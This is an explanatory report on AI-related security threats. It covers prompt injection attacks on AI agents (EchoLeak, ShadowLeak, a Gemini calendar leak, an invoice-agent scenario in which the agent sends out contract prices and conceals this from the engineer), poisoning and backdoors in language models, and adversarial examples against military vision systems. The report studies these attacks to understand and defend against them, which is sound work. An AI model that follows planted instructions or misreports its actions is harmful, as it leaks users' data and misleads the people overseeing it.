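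Encryption is the area where AI could most clearly give intruders new power. It scrambles stored files and messages so that a thief who copies them can't read them without the key. If an AI system found a practical way to break a widely used encryption method, patches and login checks would be little help, because an intruder could read intercepted messages without entering anybody's network.

In early December, NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing were a "significant threat" to the systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers can. NSA told agencies that run national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers designed to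 withstand both kinds of computer, and to isolate and monitor systems that they cannot fix at once.

NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director also said jointly that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The two documents are compatible because an agency can sensibly begin a slow, expensive upgrade before anyone can break the old encryption, particularly since NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at some risk now, unlike a password that changes next month.

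That same week Anthropic said it had discovered a method that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption. A group of specialists who assess such findings considered these threats largely hypothetical for now. So nobody has shown that AI lets intruders read well-encrypted messages today. But CISA based its finding that methods had not changed on incidents it had responded to, so the finding is not a basis for predicting mathematical discoveries.

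### What defenders get from the same tools

Defenders can use AI to look for flaws in their own programs and to sort through far more network records than people could read. GAO thinks generative AI has expanded what defenders can do. If a company finds and repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, attackers can no longer use that flaw to get in.

Even so, an attacker can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than a defender can. An intruder whose agent invents a password wastes a second, but customers may lose power if an electricity company's agent mistakes an engineer for an intruder and shuts down a control system. One policy option GAO lists is to require a person's approval before AI takes a consequential security action. That would prevent some serious mistakes, but it would also bring back part of the delay that fast intruders exploit. Other obstacles include cost and a shortage of staff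 who understand the tools.

Defenders also have some advantages. They know, or can learn, what normal activity looks like on their networks, and an agent that sends 1,500 commands an hour seldom fits that pattern. GAO does not say in its summary which side gains more overall, and that would be hard to judge without agreed criteria.

### The data that would settle it

The available figures don't give a reliable success rate. CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had been active inside nine of its 200 or more targets, which is under 5 per cent. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, or 70 per cent, a count that included cases where it had only moderate confidence. Those two rates would call for different responses. Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002 give a rate of at most 13 per cent, but they cover only about 30 targets.

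Even a good estimate of the success rate would need a comparison. CrowdStrike could take Vapor Panda, which it has tracked since 2021, and compare the group's success against similar organisations before and after it adopted ARTEX. If the rate stays the same while the number of targets grows tenfold, AI has added scale. If the group starts to succeed against organisations that had patched their software and required two-factor authentication, AI has added more than scale. A count of attacks can't show this. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October, but part of the rise may be because analysts had learned what to look for.

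Investigators would also need to publish how long victims took to notice the intruder and then to shut it out. ConnectWise first identified suspicious activity on 15 October and found the misuse of its application's credentials two days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Also on 15 October, Huntress saw an application in one customer's tenant give itself the highest administrator role, so the intruders had extensive control there by the day the supplier first noticed anything odd. Publishing these dates for a hundred intrusions, some carried out by AI agents and some by hand, would be much more useful than another report of the fastest one.

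The attackers' own skill is harder to measure, but arrests give investigators a chance to assess it. South Korean investigators could find out what the seven suspects could do before they had ARTEX, and what protections their 90 or more victims had. If most of the victims had neglected basic security, the tool mainly helped the gang find easy targets. If people with little training broke into organisations with good basic security, CISA would have to reconsider its view that only speed and scale have changed.

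## Hijacking AI agents through what they read

The intruders who used ARTEX still needed a stolen credential, an old key or an unpatched flaw to get into a network. An outsider may be able to misuse a company's AI agent without any of these, by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. The agent may then act on the text as though its owner had given the order. This is called prompt injection, and if it works often enough, a hostile actor can take over a deployed AI system without breaking into the network.

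### Instructions and data in one stream of text

The developer's standing instructions, the engineer's request and the email she wants summarised all reach the model in one prompt, and the model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from all of that text. The developer can label each part, and training can make the model more likely to follow the part labelled as instructions. But the labels are also text, and they work by making some continuations more likely than others, which a sentence in the email can also do.

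Web developers once had a problem that looks identical. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless website builds each SQL command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of his name can make the database run it. Parameterised queries solved this by having the website send the database a command with a marked gap and supply the visitor's text separately. The database treats anything in the gap as a value to look up, even if it looks like a command.

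In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argues that likening the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally good fix. He explains that a database handles commands and values differently, so programmers can keep them separate, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction. His example is a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him. The developer cannot force the model to treat the CV only as a CV.

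David C would rather developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with extensive access that is tricked into using that access for someone who has less. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix this one. He therefore advises developers to make attacks rarer and less damaging, and to keep language models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

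His argument is about guarantees and doesn't show that attacks must succeed often. People can't perfectly separate instructions from information either, which is why fraudulent emails work, but companies still let their staff read email.

Prompt injection fits Obama's ranking of intrusion ahead of machine takeover reasonably well, since a hostile person has to write the injected text. It fits less well with his claim that the threat is "not conceptually different" from existing cybersecurity work, because the flaw lies in how the model works and agencies have no fix to recommend.

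### Reading, holding and sending

Suppose the electricity company has an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. The agent reads incoming email, has access to the company's contracts and can send replies. An attack might go like this:

1. The attacker emails an invoice with an extra passage, which asks for the prices the company pays other suppliers.
2. The next morning the engineer tells the agent to deal with the new invoices, and the program puts the attacker's passage into the prompt with everything else.
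3. The model takes the passage for part of the job and writes a command to open the contracts. The program runs it, because the agent's account has that right.
4. The agent emails the prices to the attacker and tells the engineer that it has processed the invoices.

The attacker has not stolen a password, and the agent has used only the access the company gave it. The alarm for unusual logins does not go off because nobody has logged in.

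This theft depends on all three abilities. If the agent reads only documents written by the company's own staff, an outsider can't hijack it, though a resentful employee still can. If it can't open the contracts, the attacker might get it to send fraudulent replies in the company's name, but it has no secrets to reveal. If it can't send anything out, it can't deliver the prices even if it reads both the contracts and the attacker's passage.

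It is hard to block every way an agent could leak information to an outsider, since it can do so by opening a web page or writing in a shared calendar. Removing one ability also limits theft more than it limits sabotage. In a test scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a planted message makes an email assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user misses the deadline, although the assistant has revealed no secrets and sent no messages.

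### Leaks in Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's messages and files, leak confidential documents. The flaw became known as EchoLeak. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If she asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message, the data would leak as the answer appeared on her screen.

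*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the email got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, its rule for removing outside links, and its list of approved web addresses. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US national vulnerability database scored it at 7.5.

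*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw that made Copilot leak data in a similar way, but only if the user clicked a link. The flaw came to light in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. Six months after the fix, Aim had a version that needed no click.

OpenAI had a similar experience with ShadowLeak, a flaw that let a single email make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from the user's Gmail inbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring at the victim's company might not have recorded the theft. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. In September a researcher at the security company Radware reported a way around the fix, which OpenAI closed in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Much of what Microsoft and OpenAI changed concerned the route by which the data had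 left, so an attacker who found another route could still steal data.

In a case from January 2026, the company Miggo Security sent an ordinary calendar invitation with instructions for Google's assistant Gemini in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about her schedule, it wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event and gave her a harmless answer. In many companies' set-ups, an attacker could read the new event, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). Google fixed the problem after Miggo reported it.

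Researchers found all of these leaks, and no victims of EchoLeak or ShadowLeak are known. That is less reassuring than it would be for ransomware, because ransomware victims soon know they have been attacked, while an EchoLeak victim would have seen nothing stranger than a broken image.

Interest in these attacks has grown since. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, all through the same underlying flaw. A month later Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, in which the planted text reaches the model through material it reads.

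In the newest case, Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). It had used the prompts as a measure against abuse. The requests show that the technique has been used outside research laboratories, but they don't show that any agent handed anything over.

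David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Developers changed their habits only after a decade of data theft.

### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of text in a prepared task, such as an email or a file in a software project. To win, participants had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

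The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually don't have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

But the low rate for Opus 4.5 is partly due to the many poor attempts. At least one attacker succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted. When the organisers replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models. A good attack is therefore likely to be useful against other companies' agents too.

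Those models are old by the standards of late 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives July results for newer models on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers, allowed 15 attempts, succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases. They succeeded against the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 20.0, 30.4 and 43.9 per cent respectively.

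OpenAI's own test ranks the same three versions in the opposite order. Attacks hidden in material that agents process succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 against Terra and 2.94 against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two tests use different attacks and count attempts differently, so their rates may differ. Their results also differ on which version is safest, which suggests that a company choosing a model shouldn't rely on either test alone. When VentureBeat compared what developers published at the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, and Google published no results on injection.

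How easily an agent can be hijacked depends at least as much on the kind of work it does as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming task. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and in 57.1 per cent with them.

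Agents that browse the web have improved most. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent. Attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By Anthropic's own figures, attackers facing no safeguards succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 31.5 per cent against Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking.

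An independent test from October 2026 is less encouraging, though it leaves out the newest models. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 long computing tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, and planted instructions in the files and program output that the agents had to read. Over 26,220 runs with no added defence, the attacks succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average. Another language model judged most of the results, and human checkers found that it tended to miss successful attacks.

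Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time. The model often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job. It still finished the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would usually have been satisfied. No model openly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.2 per cent, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

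Nguyen and colleagues used a very simple program to connect each model to its tools. When they replayed successful attacks through two commercial programming agents, only 102 of 456 worked again. The software around the model evidently stops many attacks, so the 19.6 per cent shouldn't be read as a forecast for commercial products.

### What a 1 per cent success rate means

Anthropic says that a success rate of 1 per cent "still represents meaningful risk". Even at that rate, the chance that 100 independent hostile documents all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. In general, with a success rate *p* and *n* independent documents, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

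If the developer reduces the rate to 0.1 per cent, the chance with 100 documents falls to about 10 per cent. But an attacker can raise it back to 63 per cent by sending 1,000 documents, and sending email costs almost nothing.

Independence means that knowing the result for one document doesn't change the odds for the others. If the attacker sends the same email 100 times to the same agent, the copies will mostly succeed or fail together, and the overall chance may stay close to 1 per cent. The same happens if the 1 per cent is an average over very different agents. Suppose one agent in 100 is hijacked by every document and the others by none. An attacker who sends 100 documents to one agent picked at random still has only a 1 per cent chance of hijacking it.

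Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. A single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. Independent attempts would bring that to 38 per cent after 15, but the measured figure was 20.0 per cent. Probably some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts at the hard ones add little.

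An attacker who learns from his failures can do better than the formula predicts, but those failures can also alert the defender. David C recommends watching for failed commands, because attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack. At the original success rate of 1 per cent per document, an attacker who sends 100 documents has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the rate would reduce that chance to 39 per cent. Blocking the sender after three attempts instead would reduce it to 3 per cent, provided that he can't return under another name.

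### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Nothing firm, but it lowers the success rate | Only the developer can do it, and new attacks require more of it |
| Filtering what the model reads | Nothing firm, but it stops many known kinds of attack | False alarms, and the loss of material the user needed |
| Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data | Planted text can't add steps to the task, if the surrounding software works properly | The agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads |
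| Limiting access | The agent can't do what its account can't do | The agent is less useful |
| Human approval | A person sees certain actions before they happen | Time, and attention that soon wanders |

Anthropic trains its models on simulated web pages that contain planted instructions and rewards them for refusing to follow those instructions. This training seems to work, and to protect a model better than general intelligence does. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded 0.93 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 but 29.7 per cent against the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Training still can't guarantee that a model will resist an attack nobody has thought of, and it gives little assurance if somebody has tampered with the training itself.

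A company that buys a model can add cheap defences. Nguyen and colleagues tried several on a set of tasks where attacks succeeded especially often, 58.2 per cent of the time. A written warning in the agent's instructions worked best, cutting the success rate to 14.3 per cent. Marking where outside text began and ended cut it to 25.7 per cent. Two ready-made filters built for ordinary conversations left it at about 44 per cent.

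The warning had uneven side effects. One small Google model, Gemma-3-12B, completed 16.9 percentage points less of its work, while another, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed 42.4 points more. Testing a defence against only a fixed set of attacks can also easily make it look stronger than it is. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have easily beaten defences that had an attack success rate of zero in earlier tests.

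Filters have the same weakness. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter by looking like a normal request to a colleague. Purpose-built filters do better than the two that Nguyen and colleagues tried. With improved safeguards, including filters, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's browser fell from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent.

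Designs that separate instructions from data come closest to the SQL fix. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one of the first in 2025. In a simple version for the electricity company, one model reads only the engineer's request and writes a plan: open the invoice, find the amount, enter it in the accounts. An ordinary program carries out the plan. A second model, with no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. The attacker's passage may make the second model return a wrong amount, but it can't make the program open the contracts, because that step isn't in the plan.

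The engineer loses some flexibility. If she writes "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", the first model can't plan the work without reading the email, which ends the separation. Many jobs people want to give an agent are like this.

Least privilege, already among the US agencies' practices for developers, matters so much here because limits on access don't depend on the model behaving well. David C favours a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier has no right to open the company's contracts, so the agent loses that right while it reads the supplier's invoice. The rule is simple, but so strict that an agent that reads strangers' email could do very little. Microsoft reportedly added an option that keeps Copilot from using outside messages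 in some contexts, and Reddy and Gujral accept that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

Requiring human approval lets an agent keep its access but makes it get permission before it acts. Anthropic's browser agent, for example, asks before it publishes something, makes a purchase or shares personal data (Willison, 2025). Willison considered the agent's 11.2 per cent failure rate in its unsupervised mode "catastrophic" and could hardly imagine when using that mode would be wise.

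User approval can stop an attack only if the user sees the harmful action as a separate step. In EchoLeak, the user had nothing to approve because the data left when Copilot displayed its answer. Even when an agent does ask, an engineer who has approved fifty harmless requests that morning will probably approve the next one without reading it. Dziemian and colleagues think agents' logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively, so checking afterwards is not an easy substitute.

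### Whether anyone can close the flaw

Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible "in the general case", though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific ones. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C, a little more careful than Schneier, says there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

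To close the flaw, developers would need something like the separation between commands and data in a parameterised query, so that outside text could never change which actions an agent takes. That seems achievable for an agent with a narrow job, such as entering invoices. It is hard to see how it could work for a general assistant, because the user wants it to act on some outside text, such as a customer's email asking to move a meeting. The assistant therefore has to judge which requests to honour, and it can judge wrongly.

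Better test scores alone can't settle the matter. No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real use, it would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A longer contest would be more informative, with developers leaving one model unchanged for months and paying skilled attackers for every success. In the 2026 competition, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate against every model. If they stopped in the longer contest while the attackers were still trying hard, that would be real evidence that training can nearly eliminate the flaw.

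A company or agency can more easily test whether containment is enough. It can assume that the injection has already succeeded, let its own testers dictate the agent's every command, and see what they can steal or damage. The result depends on the agent's access rather than on the model developer's published success rates, and the test needs no new research. If the testers get little, the agent is probably safe enough to use, but if they reach the contracts, the company has to take away some of the agent's access, even if the model scores well.

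## Poisoned data and deceived sensors in military and intelligence systems

An enemy can attack a model that picks out tanks in drone footage by tampering with the examples it learns from, or by changing what its camera picks up once the model is in use. Hijacking it with an email wouldn't work, because it doesn't follow written instructions. If either method of attack works reliably in a war, armed forces and intelligence services that depend on such models have a weakness that ordinary network defence doesn't cover.

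An enemy may be able to deceive a military AI system without breaking into a computer. For example, an army could paint its trucks to confuse a drone's software, which is closer to camouflage than to a break-in.

### How poisoned data changes a model

Data poisoning works because training adjusts a model's weights to fit its examples, even if an attacker has tampered with them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of attacks on AI, that developers can usually detect poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, because its accuracy drops. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will therefore change the model's answers in only a few chosen cases.

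A backdoor makes a model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch in that class. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for facial recognition. Without the trigger such a model works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

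To poison a military model, an enemy has to get his examples into its training data. He could bribe a contractor or break into a server, but he may not need to. An army that wants to recognise foreign vehicles has to photograph them, and the enemy who owns them decides how they look and where they park. He doesn't label the photographs, but Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks that don't require control of the labels, although they typically need more poisoned examples. Researchers have tested these attacks mainly on existing image datasets, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of a government using real vehicles to carry one out.

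An enemy can also poison a model's data during retraining. Engineers often retrain the detectors that protect industrial plants on the plants' own data, because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept bad readings, and it may then miss a real attack. A military model updated during a war would be exposed in the same way, since much of the new data would show things the enemy controls.

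Developers can keep records of where their data came from, remove examples that look unusual, and train several models on different parts of the data to see whether they agree. These measures help, but Vassilev and colleagues still call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

### The 250-document experiment

Studies of poisoning in the early training of language models used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. To poison 0.1 per cent of the data for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to get 260 million tokens past the developer, or roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each.

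A team from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, generally using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

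The researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, which measures how improbable each token is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. Although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data, it acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training.

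Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean documents rarely contain the trigger phrase, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during training. It was harmless and would give an attack away. A spy would want a plausible wrong answer, such as a summary that leaves out one missile site. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing flawed code or getting round safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant.

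A second experiment came closer to a serious backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which often comes from outside contractors. How easily an attacker could get that access is less well studied, but poisoned fine-tuning data may be the more relevant risk for an armed force that adapts a commercial model to its own documents.

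Neither experiment covers everything a real attack would require. Developers train a language model further after its initial training on web pages, and the backdoor has to survive this. In one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The researchers did not test realistic safety training, and they consider earlier findings on it inconclusive. The attacker would also have to get the trigger into the finished model's input, which may be difficult if the model runs on a classified network, though less so if it processes foreign newspapers.

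Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose his documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It adds that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their pages into a training set, and less by the number of pages. That is fairly reassuring about a small criminal gang, but a government could publish on many websites and wait for years, and its opponents would have to search hundreds of billions of tokens without knowing the trigger.

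### How a small change can fool a model

An adversarial example works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Suppose *x* is a picture of a tank, stored as a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels. The correct label is *y*, *f* is the model, and *L* measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker looks for a small change *d* that makes the error as large as possible:

max L(f(x + d), y), over every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

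Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it, often low enough that a person wouldn't notice it. If the attacker wants the model to call the tank a bus, he instead looks for the change that makes "bus" the most likely answer.

Someone who has the model's weights can calculate how changing each pixel affects the error. The simplest method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error, so that d = ε · sign(∇ₓL). Stronger methods take many smaller steps and bring the result back within the limit after each one.

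Such tiny changes can work because they all push the same way. A very crude model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, add up the results, and report a tank if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is 1. A tank that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the model no longer reports it. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01.

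Real models are far more complicated, but the difference between random noise and deliberate changes still matters for the military. A model that copes well with dust, rain and a dirty lens may still do badly against a change that someone calculated to fool it.

### Why the field is harder than the laboratory

An enemy usually doesn't have the model's weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can often find an input that fools a model without them, by sending it fewer than 1,000 test inputs and observing the outputs. This is practical against an online service but hardly against a targeting system on an opponent's aircraft. The attacker could also build a substitute model and find a change to the input that fools it. The same change often fools the real model, because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. This is more likely to work if the military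 system is based on a public model, or if the attacker captures or steals a copy.

He also can't edit the pixels. He can only paint, cover or light the object, and the effect has to survive changes in distance, angle, light and camera. Researchers deal with this by simulating many conditions *t* and maximising the average error over all of them:

max average over t of L(f(t(x + d)), y)

Researchers have fooled facial recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Object detectors, which must locate an object as well as name it, are harder to fool because they examine many parts of the picture at different scales. Changes that still fool the software outdoors also tend to be easy for a person to see.

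How a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' readings. In an invented example, deception works on a camera 30 per cent of the time and on a radar 10 per cent of the time, and the two outcomes are independent.

| Rule for reporting a target | Chance that the enemy creates a false target | Chance that he hides a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 30% | 30% |
| Both sensors must agree | 3% | 37% |
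| Either sensor is enough | 37% | 3% |

A weapon that needs both sensors to agree is much less likely to fire at a bus made to look like a tank, but it is easier to hide from. The figures also depend on the enemy needing a separate trick for each sensor. A decoy with the right shape and enough metal in it might fool both.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to build defences against these attacks. A later programme, SABER, tests military systems directly. DARPA's *SABER* says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems are therefore "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could examine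 the model. People who doubt the danger can fairly cite this, but it also means that nobody has shown the systems to be safe.

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which attacks evaded ten detection methods and another in which they defeated 13 defences. The most durable approach is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers, but this takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on normal pictures. Some other methods give a mathematical guarantee, but only for fairly small models or for changes below a certain size, which a net thrown over a tank would exceed.

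Criminals' actual attacks have been much cruder than the formula. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers reviewed 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the pictures. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, including by people in masks, and prosecutors later said a man in New Jersey had used wigs. An army would probably also start with crude methods such as nets, smoke and decoys, which work without knowledge of the model.

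### What an enemy could gain

An enemy can deceive a target-recognition system by hiding a vehicle, which deprives the other side of a shot, or by creating a false target, which can waste an expensive missile. An unscrupulous enemy might gain most by making civilian vehicles look military, because the army that fired on them would take the blame.

Drones may rely on satellite navigation as well as cameras. A navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals, and someone who transmits stronger counterfeit signals can make it calculate the wrong one, which is called spoofing. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone and claimed to have captured it electronically. An Iranian engineer said his colleagues had jammed its communications and then used false navigation signals to make it land in Iran. American officials said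 it had malfunctioned. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate, and neither government has published evidence that would settle which account is true. Even if Iran's account is true, the attack deceived a navigation receiver rather than an AI model.

Intelligence services have always had to deal with false reports. An analyst who reads the original report may notice that the source has lied before or that a photograph looks staged. If a model summarises 500 reports for her, the summary may leave out such clues, and she may mistake five versions of one planted story for five independent reports that agree. An enemy could also plant instructions for the model in the reports. She can check the originals behind any important claim, but this uses up some of the time the model saved.

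Systems that recommend decisions to commanders also raise a problem of trust. The Department of Defense's guidebook for testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists "calibrated trust" among the things they should examine, meaning that people should rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. A commander who trusts a system too much will act on the enemy's deception. But if one well-publicised deception makes commanders ignore a system that is usually right, the enemy has put it out of use with very little effort.

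### Easier ways into a weapon

An intruder who can take over a weapon's computers doesn't need to fool its AI. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) covers tests of American weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers using relatively simple tools took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. Program officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure and dismissed some results as unrealistic. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without enough thought for cybersecurity, as quoted in Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018).

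GAO's findings are good support for Obama's emphasis on ordinary intrusion, but they are old. GAO warned that developers might fix the flaws before the weapons entered service, and few weapons at the time contained anything like current AI. But GAO thought the known flaws were a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every weapon or tried the full range of threats.

### The nuclear codes

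Stealing a code, as the algorithm in Obama's nuclear example was meant to do, would not be enough to launch a missile. In the American procedure, as far as it is public, the president uses a code to prove his identity when he gives an order. A command centre then sends an encrypted message to the crews, who check it against their own codes, and at least two people have to act together to launch. An intruder would need to defeat several separate systems and get past people trained to look for irregularities, which is very hard, though perhaps not impossible. In 2016, NTI's advisers on nuclear command systems all agreed that the cyber threat was "real and growing".

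Nuclear power stations and stores of nuclear material may be easier targets. NTI found in 2016 that 20 of the 47 countries it examined had no regulations on cybersecurity at nuclear facilities. Sabotage at these sites could release radiation but would not launch a missile.

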